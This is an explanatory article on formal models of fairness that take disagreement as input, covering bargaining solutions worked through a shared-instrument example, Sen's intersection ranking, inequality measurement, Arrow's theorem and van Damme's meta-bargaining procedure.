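# Formal models of fairness that start from disagreement about what is fair

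## Fixed criteria, and what changes when people disagree about them

A formal model of fairness describes mathematically a decision that affects several people and includes a precise rule, called a fairness criterion, that marks some outcomes or procedures as fair, or as fairer than others. Economists use these models to study how to divide goods, costs and the gains from cooperation, and computer scientists use them to examine software that scores, ranks or selects people. Most of this work uses single-criterion models, in which the modeller picks one criterion at the start, such as an equal split, a penalty on unequal payoffs (inequality aversion) or equal error rates across groups, and works out what follows from it.

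The people affected by a decision often hold different fairness criteria. A smaller body of work in welfare economics, bargaining theory, experimental economics and computer science starts from this disagreement. Its models take several fairness viewpoints as input. A viewpoint is the criterion that a particular person, group or agent holds, or the assumptions that lead to that criterion. The difference this makes is easiest to see by comparison with a fully worked single-criterion model.

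### What a fairness model contains

A fairness model needs a set of options, a description of the people affected, and a criterion that connects the two. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) model the division of a bundle of goods between two people as a function. The function takes the bundle and a description of each person, and returns a division. The possible divisions are the options, and the function is the criterion.

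The main difficulty is deciding what the descriptions should include. Nobody can write down everything about a person, so Yaari and Bar-Hillel include only differences that might justify a departure from equal shares, such as differences in need or taste. If the order in which the two people are listed makes no difference, people with the same description must receive the same share. A modeller who leaves out a fact has therefore already decided that it cannot justify unequal treatment.

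Bargaining theory uses even sparser descriptions. The framework that the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950, which *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) surveys, represents each party only by its payoffs, numbers that record how much it values each outcome. A bargaining problem consists of the payoff pairs that two parties can reach by agreement, plus the pair they get if they do not agree. Economists usually call that last pair the disagreement point, but "no-deal point" is less likely to be confused with disagreement about fairness. Either party can bring about the no-deal outcome by refusing to agree, while every other outcome needs the consent of both.

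An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome in every bargaining problem. Nash meant his rule to predict what rational bargainers would agree on, but Kıbrıs notes that such a rule can also serve as the kind of advice an arbitrator might give. When used as advice, a bargaining solution is a fairness criterion for bargains.

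### One problem under four criteria

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, can share an instrument for 120 hours, but it stands idle unless they agree on a schedule. A gains one unit of payoff from every hour. B needs two hours for each unit and has only 80 hours of work to run. If x is A's payoff and y is B's, the reachable pairs are those with x and y at least 0, x + 2y ≤ 120 and y ≤ 40, and the no-deal point is (0, 0). The Pareto-optimal pairs lie on the line from (40, 40) to (120, 0), where A loses two units for each unit B gains.

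Four well-known solutions give four different points on that line. In the table, (c, d) is the no-deal point, and X and Y are the most that A and B, respectively, can get while the other still receives at least its no-deal payoff.

| Solution | Rule | Outcome (x, y) | Hours for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximise (x − c)(y − d) | (60, 30) | 60 and 60 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Take the highest point where (x − c)/(X − c) = (y − d)/(Y − d) | (72, 24) | 72 and 48 |
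| Egalitarian | Take the highest point where x − c = y − d | (40, 40) | 40 and 80 |
| Utilitarian | Maximise x + y | (120, 0) | 120 and 0 |

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains. This product approaches zero as either gain does, so the rule avoids outcomes that leave one side with almost nothing. On the line x = 120 − 2y, the product is 120y − 2y², which peaks at y = 30. In this problem, that happens to be an even split of the hours.

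In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. A could get at most 120 and B at most 40, so x = 3y. This gives x = 72 and y = 24, or 60 percent of each laboratory's maximum. The egalitarian solution gives each laboratory a gain of 40, and B needs twice as many hours as A to reach it.

The utilitarian rule maximizes total utility. An hour is worth twice as much to A, so A gets every hour, and B ends up where it would have been without a deal. In *Fair Distribution*, Moulin counts this rule as a fairness criterion, "however unsettling and radical its recommendations may be at times", because sending resources to whoever makes best use of them is a standard reason people give for a division.

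The numbers differ because the solutions make different assumptions about what a payoff is. A payoff that only represents a party's preferences has no natural unit, and Nash required that changing the unit not change the actual outcome. If we count B's payoff in half-units, every y doubles, but the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions still give B 60 and 48 hours respectively. The egalitarian solution changes to 60 hours for each laboratory, and the utilitarian rule becomes indifferent between all the Pareto-optimal schedules. The last two rules compare A's payoff directly with B's, so they make sense only if a unit means the same for both laboratories.

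The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions respond differently to the limit on B's work. Without that limit, B could hope for 60 units, and both rules would choose (60, 30). With the limit, the Nash solution stays the same, because Nash held that losing options nobody had chosen should not change the agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (72, 24), because B can now hope for less. Kıbrıs reports that disagreement over whether unchosen options are really irrelevant prompted the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Kıbrıs also proves that each solution except the utilitarian one is the only rule that satisfies a particular short list of axioms. These proofs show which axioms go with each rule, but they don't settle which axioms to accept.

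All four rules are limited because they use only payoffs, so two situations with the same numbers get the same answer, whatever the numbers stand for. Yaari and Bar-Hillel tested this by asking 163 people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones, whose body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocado, and Smith, who gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. Eighty-two percent gave Jones eight grapefruit and Smith everything else, which provides each man with 800 milligrams. Another 122 people saw the same numbers presented as tastes, measured by the highest prices the two men would pay. No single criterion had a majority in this group: 28 percent chose the same division, 24 percent gave Jones nine grapefruit, and 35 percent gave him all twelve, which maximises the total. The exact percentages depend partly on the five divisions respondents could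 choose from, but the shift is far too large for that to explain it.

### When the criterion becomes an input

Suppose A's director is a utilitarian, B's director is an egalitarian, and nobody has the authority to overrule either. Anyone modeling this situation has to specify which viewpoints to admit and by what test. They also need either a combining rule, which turns the admitted viewpoints into one outcome, ranking or decision, or a reason to do without such a rule.

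Small changes in these parts matter a good deal. Admitting all four solutions as viewpoints and taking the plain average of their outcomes gives (73, 23.5). Excluding the utilitarian viewpoint as unreasonable, because it leaves B with nothing, moves the average to about (57.3, 31.3), so the admission test alone lowers A's outcome by nearly 16 units. Keeping all four but replacing the average with the median, halfway between the two middle outcomes, gives the laboratories (66, 27).

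A modeller may also choose not to combine the viewpoints. The egalitarian and utilitarian outcomes are the two ends of the Pareto-optimal line, so the only common ground among all four viewpoints is that nobody should waste hours. Without the utilitarian viewpoint, the recommendations would confine A's payoff to between 40 and 72. A range is less useful than a single answer, but it may be all that the common ground supports. Or the modeller may leave the outcome to the parties' own bargaining and ask what they will do when each has a different idea of fairness.

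Averaging is itself a view about how to treat people who disagree, and somebody may find it unfair. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence*, raises this objection to proposals that AI systems should follow society's combined moral views. Designers have to decide whose views count, how to identify them and how to combine them, and society has no single combined view independent of those decisions. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, conclude that combining people's views only moves the moral question, often to a place where it is harder to see. This seems right, and it counts against any claim that a combining rule is neutral. The objection is weaker against a model whose admission test and combining rule are stated openly, since people who reject the result can then say which part they reject.

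### Principles, facts and interests

How a model should handle a disagreement depends on its source. Sometimes people who know the same facts rank the options differently because they hold different principles. Moulin describes four principles that often conflict. Compensation makes up for disadvantages that people did not choose, and reward treats people according to what they have done. Exogenous rights are claims that hold regardless of need or merit, such as ownership or an equal vote. Fitness gives a resource to whoever can do the most good with it. When a hospital has a donor organ to allocate, compensation favours the patient who would die soonest without it, and reward favours the patient who has waited longest. Equal rights call for a lottery, and fitness favours the patient in whom the transplant is most likely to succeed. The hospital could not settle which principle to follow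 by collecting better medical data.

People can also disagree about what is fair because they disagree about facts. Two people may both hold that effort justifies higher pay and luck does not, yet disagree about a particular fortune because one attributes it to effort and the other to luck. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) separates differences in fairness views from differences in factual beliefs. Its experiment involved more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Fairness views varied between countries, largely over whether inequality caused by luck is fair. The study separately measured beliefs about how much luck and merit actually shape inequality, and both the views and the beliefs helped to explain attitudes to policy. Some conflicts between statistical criteria for risk scores also come from competing assumptions about what the data measure.

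A party may also present self-interest as principle. Laboratory A does best under the utilitarian rule, followed by Kalai–Smorodinsky, Nash and the egalitarian solution. Laboratory B's order is the reverse, as it must be when two parties choose among Pareto-optimal outcomes. Every rule therefore suits somebody, and a party's choice of principle does not show whether the party is sincere.

Experiments suggest that people may not know when their own views of fairness are biased. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had people bargain under the threat of a strike that was costly to both sides. Negotiators' judgments of a fair outcome leaned in their own favour, and the size of this bias strongly predicted how long the strikes lasted. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review later work, including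 a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, and conclude that the bias causes negotiations to fail. They trace it to selective evaluation of information and report that correcting the bias reduces the number of failures. If that is how the bias works, a bargainer can be honest and still biased, and an admission test that screens out only liars will let most of the bias through.

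So evidence can shrink some disagreements and debiasing can shrink others, but a combining rule is needed for whatever is left. Real cases are not already classified, though. Yaari and Bar-Hillel borrow from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin the example of a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials. The sculptor and the other claimants will probably disagree about whether this is a need, a taste, or a matter of productivity, and each classification favours a different division.

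### Whether competent people can reach incompatible judgments

The philosopher Christopher McMahon argues in *Reasonableness and Fairness* (2016) that careful reasoning about fairness does not always lead to one answer, so disagreements of principle can last. He starts from cooperation for mutual benefit. Each participant has a minimum, the least that makes taking part worthwhile, and a maximum, the most that participant could get if everyone else received only their minimums. If one person takes the whole surplus, the arrangement is hardly mutual. On McMahon's account, fairness consists in appropriate concessions from the maximums, which he takes to be equal concessions.

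Whether concessions are equal depends on how they are measured. McMahon offers one possible measure, (MAX − S)/(MAX − MIN), where S is what the participant gets under the proposed scheme. At the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, A concedes (120 − 72)/120 and B concedes (40 − 24)/40. Both equal 0.4, so requiring equal concessions by this measure gives that solution. At the Nash outcome, the concessions are 0.5 and 0.25. Someone could equally measure concessions in units of payoff and ask both sides to give up the same number. That happens at about (93.3, 13.3), which is not the outcome of any of the four solutions. McMahon denies that there is a single correct account of what makes concessions unequal. The parties may also dispute the minimum, since it usually depends on what each party could get elsewhere, and the others may regard that advantage as unfair.

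McMahon also claims that competent people will resolve these questions differently. They learn the word "fair" from examples and extend it to new cases by comparing them with familiar ones. Wong, in *Reasonable Disagreement*, a review of McMahon's 2009 book of that title, retells the case of assisted living for the elderly. People who think fairness requires public provision compare it to hospital care, which they already regard as required, while opponents compare it to household maintenance or companionship, which they do not. Each person judges which comparison is apt by drawing on a history of earlier cases that is too long to lay out in a discussion and partly impossible to put into words. Some give priority to effort and others to need. Shared deliberation eliminates the unreasonable views and leaves a "zone" of reasonable ones, which has limits because certain judgments, such as the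 prohibitions on murder and chattel slavery, hold for everyone. If this is right, a modeller can include several viewpoints without supposing that all but one of their holders have made a mistake, and the limits of the zone suggest a test for which ones to include.

A moral realist, who thinks that moral facts exist independently of anyone's perspective, can accept the whole account of analogies and still conclude that there is a right answer to which people have poor access. McMahon replies that competent people who know their access is poor become less certain, whereas the parties to these disputes are often adamant. Wong points out that each side may fail to recognise that the other is equally competent, and often has a stake in not recognising it. The bargaining experiments partly support this, since they show that self-interest influences judgments people sincerely hold. The parties'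 stubbornness is therefore weak evidence that no right answer exists.

McMahon himself holds that people who use the concept of fairness correctly create the facts that their judgments record. In *Reasonableness and Fairness*, a review of the 2016 book, Failer explains how this is meant to work in politics. People first make concessions over procedure, and only then turn to policy. Failer suspects that politics today is too divided even for the first step. The same doubt applies to any combining rule that relies on the parties' consent.

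### Seeking a compromise or seeking the right answer

If there is a right answer about fairness, balancing people's viewpoints against one another may be a mistake. In the conference poster *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence*, Robinson distinguishes political solutions, which aim at a fair compromise, from epistemic solutions, which aim at the truth. Robinson (2023) develops the distinction at length in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, mostly using the term "compromise" instead of "political". Both works are about how to design an AI system whose decisions affect people who disagree morally, but the distinction does not depend on AI.

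Robinson gives three everyday examples of disagreement. Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. Their beliefs are evidence, and once somebody knows that the cinema is closed, Alice's belief deserves no further weight. Carla wants to ski on holiday and Dan wants to snorkel. They have no fact to discover and need a plan that both can accept. Emma believes that she and Fred are obliged to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred believes that they are not. Their disagreement is not a clash of preferences, since they may want exactly the same things, but it is not obvious that it should be handled like the one about the cinema.

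In the example of the two laboratories, A is a utilitarian and B is an egalitarian. A political solution might split the difference at (80, 20), and it would count B's view because B holds it. An epistemic solution would estimate how probable each view is, given who holds it and why, and would discount a principle that its holder had adopted after seeing that it worked in their favor. It might then choose the schedule with the highest expected moral value, which weights each view by its probability and by how much is at stake according to that view.

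Robinson's article also considers "moral solutions", which apply a moral theory or an agreed principle largely regardless of who believes what. A single-criterion model is an example. Robinson judges moral solutions the weakest option because they are implausible when they rely on a contested theory and can't settle the whole disagreement when they use only what everyone accepts.

Robinson finds that neither compromise nor truth-seeking is better in general. Compromise seems more likely to win acceptance, but truth-seeking methods can also give everyone an equal say. Truth-seeking seems more likely to get the answer right, but while Alice and Bob agree on what would show that the cinema is open, people who disagree about morality often do not agree on what counts as evidence. Robinson therefore argues that the choice depends on moral risk, the chance of getting things morally wrong and what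 would be lost by it, which has to be judged case by case. People may also disagree about which method to use. Those divided over a seat belt law might agree to settle it by a vote, but if they are divided over voting too, they have to choose between compromise and truth-seeking again to settle that disagreement. A designer has to settle on a rule at some point, and some of the people affected may reject it.

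## Sen's proposal: rank options only where all viewpoints agree

A decision-maker who cannot settle which fairness viewpoint is right may still find that all of them favour one option over another. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposes ranking two options only in such cases and leaving every other pair unranked. Much of the debate is about how much these gaps in the ranking matter.

### Three children and a flute

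In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen describes three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no toys of his own, and Carla spent months making it. Nobody disputes these facts, so better information would not end the quarrel.

Carla's claim rests on the principle that people have a right to what they make. Libertarians hold this view, and Sen points out that some Marxists share it. An economic egalitarian, who wants to narrow gaps in people's means, would give the flute to Bob. A utilitarian would lean towards Anne, since she can play the flute and would probably enjoy it most. The utilitarian case is less clear, because Bob has so little that the flute might add more to his happiness than to hers, and letting Carla keep it would encourage people to keep making things.

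Each child wants the flute, but someone with nothing to gain could make any of the three arguments. This matters because Sen admits only reasons that survive impartial scrutiny. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) illustrates what this test excludes with Philip the Bastard from Shakespeare's *King John*, who plans to condemn the rich while he is a beggar and beggary once he is rich. Sen's method requires only that nobody has shown any of the three principles to be unreasonable. *The Ideal and the Real*, The New Republic's review of Sen's book, draws a stronger conclusion from the flute case, that every child is right.

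Dominiak argues that the utilitarian and egalitarian answers, unlike the libertarian one, depend on assumptions about social life that we are not willing to accept. If Dominiak is right, only the libertarian viewpoint is admissible, and Carla gets the flute. This objection to Sen's list of admissible principles doesn't settle how to combine viewpoints when more than one is admissible.

### The intersection ranking

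Suppose each admitted viewpoint ranks the options. Under the intersection ranking, x is at least as fair as y if and only if every admitted viewpoint ranks x at least as high as y. It is fairer than y if, in addition, at least one viewpoint ranks x strictly higher. If one viewpoint ranks x above y and another ranks y above x, the pair stays unranked.

A fourth option in the flute case would be to lock the flute in a cupboard where nobody can use it. If all three principles rank this last, the intersection ranking places giving the flute to any of the children above locking it away, but leaves the three children's claims unranked against one another. This partial ranking is still consistent, because if every viewpoint ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then every viewpoint also ranks x at least as high as z.

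In a critique of Sen, *The Aim of a Theory of Justice* (Boot, 2011) describes two ways viewpoints can agree. One option may be better by every criterion, which Sen calls dominance. Or people may weigh the criteria differently but reach the same verdict. Suppose a tax plan scores 8 for meeting need and 4 for protecting liberty, and a rival plan scores 5 for each. If w is the weight on need and 1 − w the weight on liberty, the first plan gets 4 + 4w and the rival always gets 5. Neither plan dominates, but if everyone's weight on need is between 0.4 and 0.6, they all prefer the first plan, so the intersection ranking puts it higher.

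If the modeller also admits someone who gives need a weight of only 0.2, that person scores the first plan at 4.8 and prefers its rival, so the two plans become unranked. Every viewpoint can veto a judgment of the form "x is at least as fair as y", so adding viewpoints can remove such judgments but never create them. Three viewpoints that ranked options at random would agree on a quarter of all pairs, and ten would agree on about one pair in 500. Real viewpoints should agree more often than that, but two that rank everything in opposite orders are enough to leave nothing ranked. The method therefore depends heavily on its test for admitting viewpoints. If the test is too lax, almost no options are ranked, but with too strict a test the modeller settles the dispute by excluding one side.

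### Comparing incomes when people differ about inequality

Economists have used this approach to compare income distributions since the 1970s. Most people who care about inequality agree that, other things equal, a more even distribution of the same total income is better, but they disagree about how much weight to give the poorest. A theorem identifies the comparisons on which they must still agree.

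The theorem uses the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of total income that the poorest 10 percent, 20 percent and so on receive. Perfect equality gives a straight diagonal line, and inequality makes the curve sag below it. The table shows three ways of dividing 60 units of income among three people. Its last column gives the Gini coefficient, a common index of inequality that runs from 0 at perfect equality towards 1.

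| Distribution | Share of the poorest person | Share of the poorest two | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = (10, 20, 30) | 16.7% | 50% | 0.22 |
| Y = (5, 25, 30) | 8.3% | 50% | 0.28 |
| Z = (12, 14, 34) | 20% | 43.3% | 0.24 |

Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, considers welfare functions that convert each person's income into a welfare score and add up the scores. Everyone has the same conversion formula, u, and it is strictly concave, meaning that each extra unit of income adds less than the one before. For two distributions with the same total among the same number of people, the theorem states that

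Σu(xᵢ) > Σu(yᵢ) for every strictly concave u

exactly when the Lorenz curve of x lies above that of y somewhere and below it nowhere. Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett (1973), in *Notes on the measurement of inequality*, extended the result to functions that do not simply add up individual scores. A function qualifies if it ignores who holds which income and rises whenever a richer person gives money to a poorer one without the two swapping places. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, as Aaberge (2017) notes, but Atkinson learned of them only after his own article had been accepted.

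X ranks above Y under every one of these functions. If the person with 25 in Y gives 5 to the person with 5, the result is X, so X's curve is higher than Y's at the first person and level with it after that. To get from X to Z, the middle person gives 2 units to the poorest person, which reduces inequality, and 4 to the richest, which increases it. The curves of X and Z therefore cross, and the functions disagree about which is better.

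Which option each one ranks higher depends on how much it penalises inequality. Atkinson's best-known family of functions has one parameter for this, and at zero only the total matters. For every positive value up to about 2.2, X scores higher than Z. Above that, the poorest person's 2 extra units outweigh all the other differences, and Z scores higher. If everyone agreed that the parameter should be no higher than 2, the shared ranking would place X above Z.

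The Gini coefficient, by contrast, ranks all three distributions, with X first, Z second and Y last. Atkinson objected that indices like this one rely on unstated welfare assumptions. Someone concerned mainly with the poorest person has good reason to reject the Gini's ranking of X above Z, but the single number doesn't show that this ranking is open to dispute.

The theorem's welfare functions depend only on how much each person gets, so they can't represent a claim like Carla's, which depends on who made what. The theorem also treats income as a fixed measure of how well off people are. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) let people trade after the initial division and found that the result no longer holds in general. In one of their examples, more income inequality leads to unambiguously higher welfare because prices change.

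Economists are still developing the approach. In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) study incomplete welfare rankings for cases such as climate policy and pandemics, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. They cite Sen's argument that a partial ranking can lead to practical solutions without complete agreement. One of their axioms requires that a transfer from richer to poorer count as an improvement. This axiom keeps the part of the income theorem that people who dislike inequality share, without specifying how strongly they dislike it.

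### What goes wrong when the ranking has to be complete

A modeller who wants a complete ranking might try to use majority vote where viewpoints disagree. Boot imagines three parties who agree that need, utility and liberty all matter, but rank them differently.

| Party | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Need | Utility | Liberty |
| B | Liberty | Need | Utility |
| C | Utility | Liberty | Need |

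A and B put need above utility, A and C put utility above liberty, and B and C put liberty above need. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and whichever principle is ranked first, two of the three parties would prefer a different one. Holding the votes one after another would produce a winner, but an arbitrary one. If the parties vote on need and utility first, need wins and then loses to liberty. If they start with utility and liberty, utility wins and then loses to need. The principle left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the outcome.

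The French mathematician Condorcet studied such cycles in the eighteenth century. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn several people's rankings into one social ranking, and it applies equally to rules that combine fairness viewpoints. It sets four conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible set of rankings that the viewpoints might supply.
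- **Pareto principle.** If every viewpoint ranks x above y, so does the combined ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The combined ranking of x and y depends only on how each viewpoint ranks those two, whatever it thinks of other options.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single viewpoint decides every comparison on which it has a strict preference, regardless of what the others hold.

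With at least three options and two or more viewpoints, but finitely many, no rule that always produces a complete and consistent ranking can meet all four conditions. Majority voting meets the conditions but can produce cycles. Adding up each option's positions in the rankings avoids cycles but violates independence. A single-criterion model is consistent and complete because it makes one viewpoint the dictator. The intersection ranking meets all four conditions and is always consistent, but it can be incomplete. For Boot's three parties, it ranks no principle above another, because every pair has one dissenting party.

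Another way out is to give the rule more information. Arrow's framework uses only the order in which each viewpoint ranks the options. Sen's *Social choice* (2008) surveys richer approaches that also compare how well off different people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that most theorists have moved beyond purely negative readings of Arrow's theorem and now study which assumptions to relax. Adding information helps when what is missing is about people's welfare, but it helps less with the flute. To weigh Carla's right against Bob's need, a rule would need a common unit for the two, and the libertarian and the egalitarian disagree about exactly how to weigh them.

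### Choosing when there is no best option

A partial ranking can still guide a choice. In the 2016 lecture, Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal one, which no alternative is better than. In the flute case with the cupboard, giving the flute to any of the children is maximal, but no option is optimal. Sen thinks it reasonable to choose any maximal option, although reasoning alone does not determine which one.

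Sen gives the example of Ashraf, an opponent of terrorism who can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh, in which nobody would be killed, or the murder of a thousand people somewhere else. Even after thinking as hard as he can, Ashraf may be unable to rank these two outcomes or to call them equally bad. He can still see that either is better than the destruction of all Iraq, and he has reason to prevent one of them rather than do nothing. Sen compares doing nothing to the behavior of Buridan's ass, the donkey in the philosophical legend that starved because it could not decide between two haystacks.

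Some gaps in the ranking may close later, for example when someone could find out a missing fact. Sen calls these gaps tentative, and delay may be worthwhile if the decision can wait. He calls a gap assertive when the reasoning concludes that the options cannot be ranked, and more research will not close a gap of this kind.

Leaving a pair unranked is different from calling it a tie. Income distribution Z is unranked against both X and Y, but X is better than Y. If Z were tied with both, X and Y would have to be tied too. A government that chooses one step at a time could move from X to Z, since neither is better than the other, and later from Z to Y for the same reason. It would end up with a distribution that everyone in the class considers worse than the one it started with. Maximality permits each step on its own, so a government that relies on it also has to keep track of the distributions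 it has already given up.

### How much agreement can settle

In the flute case, the intersection ranking rules out leaving the flute in the cupboard, which nobody wanted, but doesn't help decide which child should get it. Boot thinks this is typical, because the method ranks options only where there was no disagreement to resolve and otherwise just records the conflict.

Sen replies that people with different viewpoints agree about much serious injustice. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft would probably have disagreed about the place of markets in a just society, but both wanted to abolish slavery. Sen (2008), in a lecture also called *The Idea of Justice*, compares the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with the same country after that one problem is fixed. Neither society is perfectly just, but people could judge the second to be better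 without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would look like.

This reply is part of Sen's broader argument against starting from an ideal, as he thinks most modern theories of justice do. His main target is John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) derives principles for a just society from what people would choose if they did not know their own place in it. Sen doubts that even such impartial people would choose the same principles, and he denies that comparing options requires an ideal. Knowing that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world would not help anyone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. Nor can we rank options by how close they are to the ideal, because they differ from it in several ways. Someone who prefers red wine to white may like a mixture least of all, even though it is closer to red than white wine is.

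Boot answers that the useful part of an ideal theory is its criteria. To find the tallest mountain in the world, we need to compare heights, and we can use the same criterion to rank two smaller mountains. If the criterion were difficulty of climbing instead, both answers might change. Rawls's theory likewise supplies an order of priority: basic liberties come first, then fair equality of opportunity, and then a rule that allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. With that order, we can compare two imperfect societies that the intersection ranking might leave unranked.

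Comparisons need criteria, as Boot says, and the intersection ranking has a set for each viewpoint. It lacks an agreed order of priority among those sets. Rawls supplies an order that gives liberty the kind of control Arrow calls dictatorship, at least if we treat each principle as a viewpoint that only ranks the options. That order may be morally correct, but someone who puts need first would have to be persuaded of it. Boot concedes that some competing demands of justice may have no determinate order, and Sen concedes that gaps in the ranking will be more common in a comparative approach than in Rawls's imagined agreement. They still disagree partly about how many important decisions fall in those gaps, which neither of them has counted.

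Bénicourt (2010) argues in *Unlocatable Justice* that people also agree less than Sen's examples suggest. People with different conceptions of justice need not agree about famine or epidemics any more than about income tax. Even if they agree that famine is unjust, they may disagree about how to prevent it. The second point seems stronger. Few people defend famine, but governments have to choose between policies, and a shared ranking of outcomes gives a shared ranking of policies only when people also agree on what the policies would do.

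Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) rejects Sen's claim that ideal theories are redundant but agrees that theorists should spend more time on changes that would make the world more just. Valentini is harsher, arguing that most of Sen's criticisms either misrepresent Rawls or are correct but matter little. Both critiques are mainly about whether political philosophers need an ideal theory, so someone could accept either and still use the intersection ranking to compare tax plans.

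*On Sen on comparative justice* objects from the opposite direction. It argues that if values are as plural as Sen believes, justice is only one of them and should not be the master idea. The gaps in the ranking would then matter less, because a decision-maker could turn to other values when fairness does not settle the choice. A parent who cannot say which child has the fairest claim to the flute might still give it to Carla because she is the most upset.

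## Van Damme's model: bargainers who propose different solutions

The two laboratories that share an instrument need a schedule, and a partial ranking may not give them one. If A argues for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, with payoffs of (72, 24), and B argues for the Nash solution, with payoffs of (60, 30), the intersection ranking leaves the two outcomes unranked. In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, Eric van Damme (1986) studied a procedure that starts with both proposals and works towards a single outcome.

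Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit van Damme with introducing the idea that parties to the same bargaining problem may hold different notions of fairness. Economists call the study of such problems meta-bargaining, because the parties disagree about which rule should settle their bargain. Proposing a rule commits a party to more than demanding a certain payoff would, because the rule may select a different outcome when the set of reachable outcomes changes, and the party has to stand by it.

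### The procedure

Each party proposes one bargaining solution and keeps it throughout. In every round, both solutions are applied afresh to the payoff pairs that are still available. A's demand is the payoff that A's solution gives A, and B's demand is the payoff that B's solution gives B. The next round keeps only the pairs in which neither party gets more than it demanded. If Sₜ is the set of available pairs in round t, and aₜ and bₜ are the two demands, then

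Sₜ₊₁ = {(x, y) in Sₜ : x ≤ aₜ and y ≤ bₜ}.

A party can hardly complain about losing outcomes that would have given it more than its own rule called for.

In the first round, laboratory A demands 72 and laboratory B demands 30. These demands are incompatible because x + 2y cannot exceed 120, and 72 + 2 × 30 is 132. The procedure therefore caps A's payoff at 72 and B's at 30, and the laboratories apply their solutions again.

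| Round | Most that A and B can get | A's proposal (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | B's proposal (Nash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 and 40 | (72, 24) | (60, 30) |
| 2 | 72 and 30 | (65.5, 27.3) | (60, 30) |
| 3 | 65.5 and 30 | (62.6, 28.7) | (60, 30) |
| 4 | 62.6 and 30 | (61.3, 29.4) | (60, 30) |

In the second round the maximums are 72 and 30, so A's solution requires x/72 = y/30, and the line x + 2y = 120 then gives (65.5, 27.3). In general, if A's last demand was a, its next one is 120a/(a + 60). Each round therefore multiplies the gap between A's demand and 60 by 60/(a + 60), which is less than one half. A's demand falls towards 60 without passing it, so A's proposal converges on (60, 30), which B proposes in every round.

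In van Damme's model, the parties may propose only solutions that are Pareto-optimal, do not depend on the units in which either party's payoff is measured, and treat the parties alike when the problem is symmetric. A solution must also be risk-sensitive, meaning that a party never does worse when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions meet all four conditions, but the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions are excluded because they depend on the units of payoff. A utilitarian director at A and an egalitarian director at B therefore could not propose the solutions they consider fair.

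If they were allowed to bring them, A would demand 120 and B would demand 40. These are already the most each can get, so the caps would remove nothing and every later round would repeat the first. The usual way to complete the rule is to give the parties their no-deal payoffs if their proposals never converge, which here would leave the instrument unused.

The admissible solutions still allow a wide range of outcomes. Van Damme proves that in any given problem their outcomes form a closed and connected set, which on the laboratories' Pareto-optimal line is an unbroken segment. Since (60, 30) and (72, 24) both belong to it, so does every point between them. A laboratory that wants (67, 26.5) can therefore find an admissible general principle that selects it. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, notes that bargainers can pick the axioms that favour their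 own position, and van Damme's result suggests that this would be easy.

### Why proposing the Nash solution is the equilibrium choice

Suppose that each laboratory may propose either of the two solutions, and that it cares only about its payoff. The procedure then gives these results:

| | B proposes Nash | B proposes Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A proposes Nash** | (60, 30) | (60, 24) |
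| **A proposes Kalai–Smorodinsky** | (60, 30) | (72, 24) |

B gets 30 by proposing the Nash solution and 24 otherwise, whatever A does. Once B proposes it, A gets 60 either way. A would like both sides to propose Kalai–Smorodinsky, but B would then gain 6 by switching to the Nash solution. A Nash equilibrium, which is a separate idea from the Nash bargaining solution, is a pair of choices from which neither party can gain by switching alone. The table has two equilibria, one in each row of the left-hand column, and both lead to (60, 30).

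A could thus keep proposing Kalai–Smorodinsky in this problem without losing anything, but only because B's workload is limited and A's is not. If A had the limited workload instead, the roles would be reversed, and A would lose by not proposing Nash. Van Damme proved that the Nash solution is the only admissible solution that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem.

Half of the theorem is easy to see. If B proposes the Nash solution and A demands at least 60, the outcome (60, 30) remains available and B's proposal doesn't change, so any agreement has to be at that point. If A demands less than 60, the cap limits A to that demand. So A can't get more than 60, which it would get by also proposing the Nash solution. The same reasoning applies to B and to any other problem.

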